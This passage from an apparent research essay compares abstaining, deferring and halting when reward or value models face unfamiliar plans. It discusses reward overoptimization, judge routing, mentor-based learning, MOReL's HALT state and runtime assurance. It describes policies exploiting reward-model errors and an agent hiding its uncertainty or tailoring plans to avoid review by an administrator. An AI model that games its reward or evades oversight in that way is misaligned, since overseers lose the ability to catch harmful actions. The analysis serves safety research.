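In the test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote N answers to each problem, with N up to 512, and the system kept the one with the highest score. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best N and then at N = 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult non-mathematical tasks. "Familiarity alone" means choosing the answer with the smallest penalty and ignoring the reward model's score.

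| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the plain reward model lost almost eight points as the number of answers grew. The penalty cut that loss to 1.5 points and also raised the peak.

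The BigBench-Hard result is more troubling. A scorer with no information about the problems would do equally well at every N, because a random pick from 512 answers is as good as a random pick from two. The reward model's accuracy instead fell to 1.7%, so its highest scores must have gone disproportionately to wrong answers. Yu and colleagues explain that on problems much harder than the reward model's training data, its scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

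Subtracting a penalty from a score makes sense only if the score contains useful information. On BigBench-Hard it apparently didn't, since adding the reward model to the familiarity signal halved the final accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. The reward model should have abstained on the whole benchmark, with the most typical answer as the fallback. The penalty alone can't be used to detect this, because it measures how unusual each answer is, not whether the reward model can rank answers to this kind of problem.

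Some of the familiarity signal's gain may also have come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a simple program could do. The GSM8K prompts asked for the final number in a fixed format, so answers in that format would have been more familiar to the predictor. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong and ignored the format, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. On another question, the penalty lifted a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. The policy and the reward model were also small, so the same numbers may not hold for current models.

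The predictor must be chosen carefully. When it was used to predict the output of a randomly initialized network, as is common in research on curiosity, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%. More complex predictors matched the reward model's features more accurately but were slightly worse at choosing answers, probably because they had also learned to predict the features of unusual answers.

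### Keeping a policy inside the support

Caution applies to finished answers, while Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) applies a penalty to single tokens during training. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*.

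BSPO gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in the comparison data. A token counts as supported if this output gives it a probability above 0.0001. Reinforcement learning often uses another network, the critic, to estimate the value of each token, meaning the total reward the policy can expect after writing it. BSPO changes what the critic learns:

- value of a supported token = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next token
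- value of an unsupported token = the lowest possible value

Here γ is a discount on later rewards. Because each value includes the value of what follows, an opening that tends to lead to unsupported tokens also loses value, and the policy learns to steer away from them earlier. Once the policy writes only supported tokens, the penalty no longer affects the value of any supported token. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the method, training then steadily improves the policy until it is the best one within the support. A KL penalty has no such guarantee, since it pulls the policy back toward its starting point whether or not the reward model is reliable farther away.

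To test this, they used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on its outputs. In one run, the proxy agreed with the larger model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Two repeat runs showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The token test, though crude, finds responses that the proxy scores unreliably.

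The researchers then trained policies with proxies of three sizes. The proxy reward rose under every method, but the larger model's score eventually fell with most of the five alternatives to BSPO, which included ordinary training, a KL penalty, and four-member ensembles that used the worst-member and variance rules. With BSPO, that score kept rising and ended higher than with any other method.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o replaced human judges, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The starting policy was rated 1178.

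| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1182 | 1164 |
| Worst member of an ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

The worst-member rule prevented most of the decline but produced little improvement, whereas BSPO's final policy beat the starting policy in about 62% of comparisons. This is good evidence that a penalty can be strict about unfamiliar responses without suppressing familiar ones, although the starting policy, Alpaca-7B, was a weak model from 2023 with plenty of room for improvement.

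This notion of support is too narrow for an agent. BSPO marks a token as unsupported when it is unlikely given the text so far, and the plan to delete the orders table may contain no unlikely tokens. The company's chat comparisons include code, where a command to delete a table is not unusual, but they don't include a situation where a live website depends on that table. BSPO would therefore probably not lower the plan's score. Dai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

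### Good answers that look strange

People usually object to pessimism because it penalizes good new ideas along with bad ones. Armstrong's correction for unfamiliar frames would likewise lower the score of an excellent new plan for the orders table.

Yu and colleagues accept this complaint about an earlier method, which limits how far the selected answers as a whole may drift from what the policy normally writes. They consider that method too conservative because it blocks good but slightly unusual answers along with the hacks. Their method penalizes each answer individually, so a good answer with a modest penalty can still be selected. On GSM8K, the cautious system's best accuracy was 3.3 points above the plain reward model's best, so caution evidently did little harm there.

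Grade-school problems leave little room for originality, though, and the proof behind the method assumes that the true reward depends only on familiar features and that all the reward model's errors lie in unfamiliar ones. Under these assumptions, nothing new in an answer could make it good.

Dai and colleagues reply that a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point, while BSPO lets it explore everything the reward model can judge. Their policy moved farther from its starting point than KL-penalized policies could without overoptimization. This answers the objection that pessimism harms familiar responses, but it doesn't help with an excellent new plan, because the best policy BSPO can reach is by definition the best one inside the support.

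There is also some evidence that early caution can make later reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested the common advice to begin with conservative training, which keeps a policy close to well-supported behavior, before letting it learn from a reward model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three levels of conservatism, then trained each version further against an ensemble. The more conservative the first stage was, the more damage reward hacking did in the second, which they attribute to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. With only three levels, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The experiment also made the policy conservative rather than the scores, so it is stronger evidence against cautious training as preparation for less cautious training than against pessimistic scoring.

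A defender of pessimism can admit that it rejects some good original plans. If nothing in the value model's data separates an original plan from a disastrous one, any rule that accepts the first will also accept the second. When a success gains 1 and a mistake loses 1,000, rejecting both is the smaller error. I find this convincing for the orders table, but much less so for a policy learning to write stories or suggest research ideas, where a bad attempt does almost no harm and the good ones are often unlike anything in the training data.

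Even where abstaining is worth the good plans it loses, the company will go on losing them. Nobody judges the plans that the agent drops, so an equally good plan next month will look just as unfamiliar. The training data will cover more kinds of plans only if someone with better judgment reviews some of the dropped ones.

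## The case for deferring: send uncertain cases to a better judge

Deferring lets a stronger model or a person judge the plans that an abstaining system drops. In the database case, the administrator might notice that the billing program still reads the orders table and reject the plan to delete it. If the plan is sound, the administrator approves it and the website gets faster, whereas a deliberately low score would have prevented that improvement. Either way, the company gains a labeled example of an unfamiliar kind of plan.

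Deferring works only if the value model sends the right cases and the judge does better on them than the value model would have. The evidence for both is fairly good when a stronger language model judges ordinary benchmark questions, but there is much less evidence for anything like the orders table.

### A preference model with a judge on call

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of deferring. It pairs a small, fast value model with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict and is too slow to judge every response in a training run.

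Xu and colleagues' value model is a preference model, which reads a prompt with two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. They avoided ordinary reward models because two such models can agree on every comparison and still give the same response very different scores, so a difference in scores may not reflect uncertainty. The outcome of a comparison doesn't have this ambiguity. They trained the preference model from Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 human comparisons, showing it each pair in both orders so that it wouldn't favor whichever response came first.

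The uncertainty score comes from a method called a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. The model turns each pair into a list of features, φ. After training, a matrix Σ records how well the training pairs covered each direction in the space of features, with small values where coverage was good. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀΣφ)

The term φᵀΣφ is close to zero for a pair like those in the training data and grows as the pair becomes less like them. The value of u is about 1.05 when the term is 0.01 and about 1.41 when it is 0.1.

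This score deliberately excludes the uncertainty that arises when two responses are equally good. In that case, the predicted preference is near 50% however much training data the model has, and a better judge can't find a winner either. Deferring to the judge is justified only when the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it.

When u exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which picks the better response or calls a tie. The system then replaces the predicted difference in reward with 2, −2 or 0. During training, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its average difference in reward from the other three. Suppose the preference model puts response A ahead of the others by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. A's advantage is 0.53, so training makes A more likely. If the third pair is unfamiliar and DeepSeek-R1 picks the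 other response, the 0.3 becomes −2. A's advantage falls to −0.23, so training makes A less likely.

### What the judge added

Xu and colleagues compared this router with one that sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The table shows accuracy in percent on RM-Bench. In its hard subset, the worse response has the more appealing style.

| Pairs sent to the judge | All: uncertain pairs sent | All: random pairs sent | Hard: uncertain pairs sent | Hard: random pairs sent |
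|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

On its own, the preference model did worse than guessing on the hard subset. Results were best when the judge decided every pair, so the only reason to use the preference model for any pairs on this benchmark is to save time and money. Sending every pair to the judge took 5,642 seconds, sending 44.1% took 3,007, and sending none took 518.

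The table also gives an idea of how many errors the router misses. Letting the judge decide every pair raised accuracy by 20.1 points. Sending it a random 44.1% of the pairs captured 45% of that gain, about what one would expect, while sending it the most uncertain ones captured 69%. The uncertainty score is clearly useful, but the other 31% of the gain was in pairs that the preference model treated as familiar, so the judge never saw these silent failures and could not correct them.

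On the chat questions in RewardBench, the preference model alone scored 95.8%, slightly above the 95.5% for the judge, DeepSeek-R1, alone. The combined system reached 98.3% when it sent 42.5% of the whole benchmark's pairs to the judge. A small model trained on human comparisons may capture some things about people's tastes that a stronger general model misses.

The trained policy improved much less. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, its win rate against an older GPT-4 model was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the router sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge, and 28.5% with random routing. The margins of error were about two points on each side, so these results don't establish that routing helped. Training made only one pass over about 19,000 prompts, which may have been too short for the policy to find the preference model's worst errors.

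### When a question is worth its cost

Under the rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. This is a better rule than always sending the most unfamiliar cases.

Suppose asking the administrator a question adds a loss of 2. A plan involving brand-new search software might have an expected loss of 10 if the value model decides and 9 if the administrator does, because the software is new to both. The administrator's decision would reduce the loss by only 1, which is less than the 2 that asking adds. For a plan to delete a table, the administrator's decision might reduce the expected loss from 5 to 0.5, so the company should ask, even if that plan is more familiar to the value model.

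An agent's early mistakes can be irreversible, so help is usually most useful before the agent commits to an action. For example, the administrator's advice about the orders table is much less useful after the agent has deleted it.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested deferring one action at a time in simulated household tasks and grid worlds, where a single wrong step could ruin the attempt. It used no value model. Instead, a small language model proposed each action, and a larger one took over when the word probabilities in the proposal showed too much uncertainty. In the household tasks, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that could defer to GPT-5.2 succeeded 80.8% of the time, against 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. Across the experiments, deferring about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model. However, deferring at random moments succeeded 77.0% of the time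 in the household tasks, so it is hard to say how much the uncertainty score contributed.

### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

A system that needs an administrator to approve every plan saves the company little work. Ideally, it would learn from the administrator's answers and ask less often, without causing a disaster while it learns. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this is possible.

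In this model, an agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the action they would take. A value model used as a gate fits this description if its two actions are "approve" and "reject". The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's goal is to maximize it.

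Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, and counts an agent as successful if its average loss per step shrinks toward zero. That standard is too weak when harm is permanent. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has an excellent average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a disaster is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's. As the number of steps grows, they want both this regret and the share of steps where the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

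Their first theorem is discouraging because it shows that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent that asks about a share of cases approaching zero. In that worst case, the mentor would have stayed safe throughout, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. Suppose there are a million sections, and the agent takes a hundred million steps and asks 100,000 questions. It never asks about at least 900,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and about 45 million of its guesses will be wrong. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in four million, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

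The outlook is much better if the mentor's decisions follow a learnable pattern. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension or VC dimension, both of which measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can fit. A finite VC dimension is the weaker condition, and it is enough only if the inputs are also somewhat random. An administrator who rejects every deletion without a tested backup follows a learnable pattern, but one who judges each table by a separate, unrelated rule may not.

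For mentors of the learnable kind, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently. This makes wrong actions rare. The agent also asks whenever the mentor has not yet chosen the agent's intended action on a similar enough input. So if the agent does take a wrong action alone, the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar case, which limits the harm.

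Xu and colleagues' router has no equivalent of the random questions. Random questions can reach inputs that look familiar, which is where the router's silent failures occur. The company could copy the idea by sending the administrator a small random sample of the plans that the value model scored with high confidence.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that have to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't learn which is which by trial and error, because its first choice is permanent. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of questions both approach zero. The shortfall is measured against the path the mentor would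 have taken from the same start, so an agent that has wrecked the database gets no credit for managing what is left well.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a different trigger. Its agent hands control to a mentor whenever its estimate of future value falls to a fixed low level. In the long run, the agent provably does at least as well as each of its mentors almost all of the time.

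### Is a similar case a safe guide?

The theorems by Plaut and colleagues depend on an assumption they call local generalization. Suppose the agent is in situation s and copies what the mentor did in an earlier situation, s′. The resulting loss can be at most proportional to the distance between the two situations:

|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

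Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding of the images would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs accurate distances within the encoding, but doesn't need to know the encoding itself.

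That requirement is hard for language models to meet. Two plans might be identical except that one deletes the orders table on a test server and the other deletes it on the live server. Most measures of textual similarity would put them very close together, yet the administrator's approval of one is a poor guide to whether the other is acceptable. An encoding could satisfy the assumption by placing situations with different right answers far apart, but calculating those distances would require knowing the right answers.

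The features inside a large model fall somewhere between these extremes. They may separate the test server from the live one, but training a value model on chat would do little to make that difference large. Local generalization seems plausible for recipes and summaries, where changing a few words usually changes the quality only a little, but doubtful for actions whose consequences depend on one word.

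Even with perfect distances, the agent may have to ask many questions. In the follow-up, the upper limit on the rate of questions falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. After a million steps, ignoring constants, the limit is about 3% for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. For n = 4,096, the number of features in the Llama model that Xu and colleagues used, it is 99.8%. Real situations probably vary in far fewer ways than that, and the limit describes the worst case. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that starting with a set of demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions.

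A later experiment suggests that practical detectors may be far from what the theorems require. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes work by Plaut, Czempin and others on CoinRun, the game with the displaced coin. The agent could hand a level over to an expert, and the researchers compared ways of deciding when. The more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods ignored the input and asked with a fixed probability at every step. It worked because an agent that has spent a long time in a level has probably missed the coin, and missing the coin does no harm in CoinRun, so the agent can ask for help afterward. The same method would be useless for a deletion that takes a second, because the agent would probably finish before asking.

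### Delay, cost and shared blind spots

A person may take hours to answer and can handle only so many requests. Plaut accepts the delay and proposes that the agent do nothing, or follow a cautious routine, until help arrives. Delay is a much smaller problem when the judge is a model. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, the router sent between 92 and 276 of the 1,536 comparisons in each batch to a service that could handle 200 a minute.

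Newer systems are faster still. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. In a live test, the median answer took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone. On 1,610 pairs of responses, the combined system sent 31% to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

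The savings shrink when the cheap model judges poorly. On two new sets of questions where Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it had to send GPT-6 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. The researchers had also labeled 100 examples from each set to choose the thresholds, which the company couldn't do for a kind of plan it had never seen.

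A second judge that shares the first one's blind spots is a more serious problem than one that is slow or expensive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language-model judges on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On Jev's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated these errors. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of the inexpensive judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers.

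Some of this agreement may be due to the human ratings. On most of the panels with graded scales, Jev and all three judges gave lower ratings than people did, which Rao and Callison-Burch note could be explained by unstated rating conventions. Even so, the 96% figure is a strong reason not to treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging, probably because of the types of questions they used. Jev trailed GPT-6 by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer. When people reviewed 69 disputed verdicts from JudgeBench, a test of objective correctness, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. Extra reasoning helps less when the right verdict depends on what people want. A stronger model is therefore probably more useful for checking whether the database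 plan will run than for deciding whether the company can tolerate losing its order history.

A stronger model also can't take account of facts that nobody gives it. If the plan never mentions the billing program, GPT-6 may miss the danger just as the reward model did, while the administrator remembers it. But the administrator may be the weaker judge if the agent understands databases much better. A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases that the value model sends, and the company can measure that only by checking some of the judge's verdicts against what happened.

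*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers partial protection by arranging judges in a chain. Each judge sends the cases it can't settle to the next, with thresholds set using human labels. In tests on a dataset of summaries, the accepted verdicts agreed with people at close to the target rate for targets between 70% and 95%. But the method's guarantee, like the one for Pan and colleagues' score ranges, is weakest for unfamiliar cases.

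Deferring also requires the system to ask for help when it is uncertain. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent could hide its uncertainty, and wants developers to train agents to be unsure of their own objective so that they have a reason to seek help. The off-switch game uses the same idea. Having a separate value model decide which plans to send to the administrator relies less on the agent's honesty, but the agent could still learn to write plans that the value model scores confidently, and those would never reach the administrator.

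Plaut describes a later result with Liaw for an agent that has no mentor to ask and must choose between acting and a safe fallback with a reward of zero. The agent acts only on inputs fairly close to familiar ones and stops acting in areas where the results are bad. Over longer periods, it can explore farther from familiar inputs. Its average loss relative to the best policy approaches zero if rewards change smoothly with distance and the inputs arrive independently. However, this agent abstains rather than defers, and the guarantee holds only if the fallback really is safe.

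## The case for halting: stop when the value model is out of its depth

Halting makes sense when the company can tolerate a stopped agent but not a destroyed table. If the maintenance agent stops at the deletion plan, the website stays slow and the orders are safe. The harm from the delay grows by a fairly predictable amount each hour until someone restarts the task, and the stopped task gives people a reason to find out what went wrong. If the plan instead gets a wrong score of 3.1, the damage has no obvious limit, and because the score looks normal, the company may approve several more bad plans before anyone investigates.

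Halting also gives a confused agent fewer chances to get a harmful plan past the detector. Suppose the agent has misunderstood the task, so that every plan it writes is harmful, and the company's detector misses one harmful plan in twenty. If the system drops each flagged plan and has the agent write another, the chance that a harmful one gets through within twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming the misses are independent. If the system halts at the first flag, the chance is 5%.

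Most of the technical support for halting comes from outside the study of value models. The three ideas below concern predicting an action's effects, machine learning in general, and controlling aircraft and other machines. All three must be adapted to apply to a reward model, and they support halting less strongly once adapted.

### Stopping an action, a task or a training run

A system can halt a single command, the whole task or, in training, the whole run. If it blocks only a command, such as one that deletes the orders table, the agent can carry on with the task. This differs from abstaining mainly in that someone gets an alert.

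A training run is usually easier to stop safely than a task in progress, because developers can save the policy and resume from the saved copy. Stopping a half-finished task can itself cause an accident. For example, a website may already point at a new table while some orders still arrive in the old one.

The levels also need different triggers. Xu and colleagues' router found uncertain comparisons in every batch, so a rule that halted training at the first one would have stopped their runs almost at once. A more workable rule would halt training when the usual share of uncertain comparisons changes, for example by doubling. One unfamiliar plan may be enough reason to halt an agent that has permission to delete tables.

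### A HALT state that the agent learns to avoid

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) gave halting its clearest technical form. It is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. The agent first learns a dynamics model, which predicts what will follow each action, and then uses that model to plan. Without a safeguard, planning tends to find actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good, much as a policy in training finds responses that a reward model overrates.

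MOReL's safeguard begins with a detector that labels each situation-action pair known or unknown. A pair is known only if the dynamics model's prediction is guaranteed to be close to the truth, so the model happens to be right about some unknown pairs. In the experiments, four neural networks each predicted the next situation, and a pair counted as unknown if any two of the predictions were too far apart.

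Every unknown pair then leads to HALT, an artificial state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of −κ at each step. Known pairs keep their predicted results and ordinary rewards.

Suppose the reward for each hour is 0 while the website is slow, 0.4 if it is somewhat faster, 1 if it is fast and −5 if it is down. A reward one hour later counts for 90% as much, so a reward of x in every hour is worth x / (1 − 0.9), or 10x. κ is 5, the size of the penalty for an hour of outage. The agent has three actions, and the four networks' estimates differ for the third.

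| Action | Known? | Value in the ordinary model | Value with HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the database alone | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Add an index | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Move the orders and delete the original table | No | 10 | −44 |

The last figure is the discounted sum of a reward of 1 in the first hour and −5 in every later hour, or 1 + 0.9 × (−5) / (1 − 0.9). An agent planning in the ordinary model would delete the table, but with HALT it adds the index.

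HALT exists only in the model used for planning, where it leads the agent to choose other actions, so the agent in this example never enters HALT or stops. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) likewise says that the best policy in such a model will tend to avoid actions for which the model's error is high.

A finished MOReL policy therefore has no mechanism for stopping. If all three actions were unknown, each would get the same −45 for the hours spent in HALT. They would differ only in the first hour's reward, so the agent would delete the table. To make the agent stop, the company would have to keep the detector running after training and connect it to something that can block the agent's commands.

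### What MOReL guarantees

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy can't do much worse in reality than it does in the model with HALT. Leaving aside errors about the starting situation, the shortfall is at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount (0.9 here), R is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty, and α is the largest error in the model's probabilities for known pairs. With R = 5 and α = 0.01, the shortfall could be as large as 9, more than twice the value of adding the index. The model's error would have to be about 0.001 before the guarantee told the company much.

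Avoiding HALT can also lower the agent's return, because the best policy may need an unknown action. If predictions for known pairs are accurate, the agent loses at most 2R / (1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. If that policy needs one immediately, the limit is 100, which is the whole range of possible values, so it guarantees nothing. If it needs one only after 44 steps, the limit is about 1. Kidambi and colleagues also show that no method working from the same kind of records can do much better in the worst case.

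In tests on four simulated creatures learning to move, MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 datasets, compared with 5 for the next best method. Planning without HALT worked well at first, but on three of the creatures, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily. The records still limited what the agent could learn. On the four-legged Ant, the agent scored 3,663 when it learned from a partly trained policy's records and 1,001 when it learned from records of random movement.

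### Hard stops, penalties and learned rewards

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats MOReL as the standard method of its kind, but other researchers have changed both the penalty and the assumptions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and has no cutoff between known and unknown. In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison on a second set of 12 datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, although MOPO scored higher on all four datasets for one creature. The methods also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence for hard cutoffs.

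*Survival Instinct* also comes closest to the problem of value models. The original MOReL assumes that the reward is known and checks only the dynamics model, so it would not catch a wrong score of 3.1. *Survival Instinct* analyzes a variant that also learns the reward from data and proves a performance guarantee for it.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the plan at an unknown pair with no further reward, whereas MOReL imposes a continuing penalty. This is gentler, but the agent may prefer an ending worth zero when continuing would bring negative rewards. Suppose the website is down and the only known repair takes three hours, after which the reward returns to 0. The repair is worth about −13.6. An unknown action gives a reward of −5 in the first hour and then ends the plan, so its total is −5 and the agent would choose it.

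The company could apply the same kind of cutoff to its ten reward models. Their scores for the deletion plan range from −2 to 2, so a rule that allowed a spread of at most 1 would mark the plan as unknown. But the rule would also reject a plan with scores from 5 to 9, even though the lowest score is excellent. The worst-member rule from the case for abstaining would give that plan a 5 and accept it.

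### Be accurate or say "I don't know"

MOReL puts no limit on how many actions its detector may mark as unknown, and a detector that marked everything would never miss an error. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets such a limit. In its framework, KWIK, an adversary picks an input at each step, and the learner must either answer to within ε of the truth or say "I don't know". After a refusal, the learner observes the right answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure can be at most δ. The number of refusals must also stay within a bound that depends on ε, δ and the kind of function the learner is learning.

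In one of their examples, each road has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The learner has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, so the learner can answer even though it has never seen such a road. The data don't determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the learner has to refuse to answer for that road. Ordinary regression might guess a weight of 1 for every feature, which fits both observations. A driver relying on that guess would keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12.

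Without noise, a learner of this kind refuses at most once per feature, because each answer settles a new direction. This is relevant to reward models, which commonly end by computing a weighted sum of a language model's internal features. With the 4,096 features of Xu and colleagues' Llama model, the limit would be 4,096 refusals if the features stay fixed and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. But human verdicts are noisy, and the bound for noisy answers grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where d is the number of features. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about 700 trillion refusals. A real learner might refuse far less often, but the guarantee is useless at this scale.

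A learner that must never be wrong may have to refuse to answer many times before it learns even a simple rule. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if certain facts all hold, such as that a tested backup exists and that no other program reads the table. The learner has 40 candidate facts and doesn't know which ones matter. If it answers "unacceptable" whenever it is unsure, it makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them rejections of good plans. Li, Littman and Walsh show that a KWIK learner, which must refuse to answer whenever it is unsure, may need on the order of 2^20 refusals, or about a million. For rules like this, a cautious default is far less burdensome than refusing to answer, although someone still has to tell the learner when it has rejected a good plan.

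The accuracy requirement also assumes that the truth is among the functions the learner considers. If it isn't, the learner can fail silently by giving a wrong answer instead of refusing. Language models used as judges are even further from the KWIK standard. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models of the time misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five.

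KWIK doesn't specify what should happen after a refusal. Li, Littman and Walsh were mainly interested in exploration, so the driver in their example tries the unknown road, whereas a MOReL agent would avoid it. A system that gets the answer from an administrator is deferring. If it halts instead and nobody supplies the answer, it learns nothing and will refuse the same input next time.

### A simple controller in reserve

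An aircraft in flight can't wait for someone to restart it, so engineers use runtime assurance, which monitors a system while it operates and intervenes before it does something unsafe. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024) traces the term to 1999 and its use to the aerospace, automotive and nuclear power industries.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. An advanced controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine, while a simpler one that engineers have verified stands by. A monitor switches control to the simple controller when the machine is about to leave the region where that controller could still keep it safe. Similarly, a program can sort a list with a fast, untested routine, check that the result is in order and contains the same items, and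 run a slow, proven routine if the check fails.

The untested part can be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of CPS* (2021) describes a system for preventing midair collisions among F-16s, with neural networks as the advanced controller. In one scenario, the networks alone caused a collision, but with the Simplex design the aircraft passed safely in a roundabout-like pattern. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, from NASA's technical reports, gives a general mathematical version that also allows for machine-learning controllers.

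For the orders table, the monitor could be a short program that blocks any deletion unless someone has recently restored the backup successfully. The simple controller would leave the tables as they are and keep the website running. The check has to run before the command, because no controller can recover the orders afterward.

This arrangement doesn't require the value model to recognize that a plan is unfamiliar. The monitor would block a deletion without a backup whether the plan scored 3.1 or −2, and whether the training data contained many similar plans or none. That is a large advantage over MOReL and KWIK, but someone must be able to state the danger as a condition that a program can check. Engineers can do this for the distance between two aircraft or a missing backup. They can't do it for whether a summary is misleading or a research idea is good, which are the kinds of judgments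 developers train reward models to make. Engineers also have to prove that the simple controller is safe for the particular machine, since simple behavior isn't automatically safe.

### Microsoft's draft code

Some developers now want the acting model itself to stop. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the company's MAI models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

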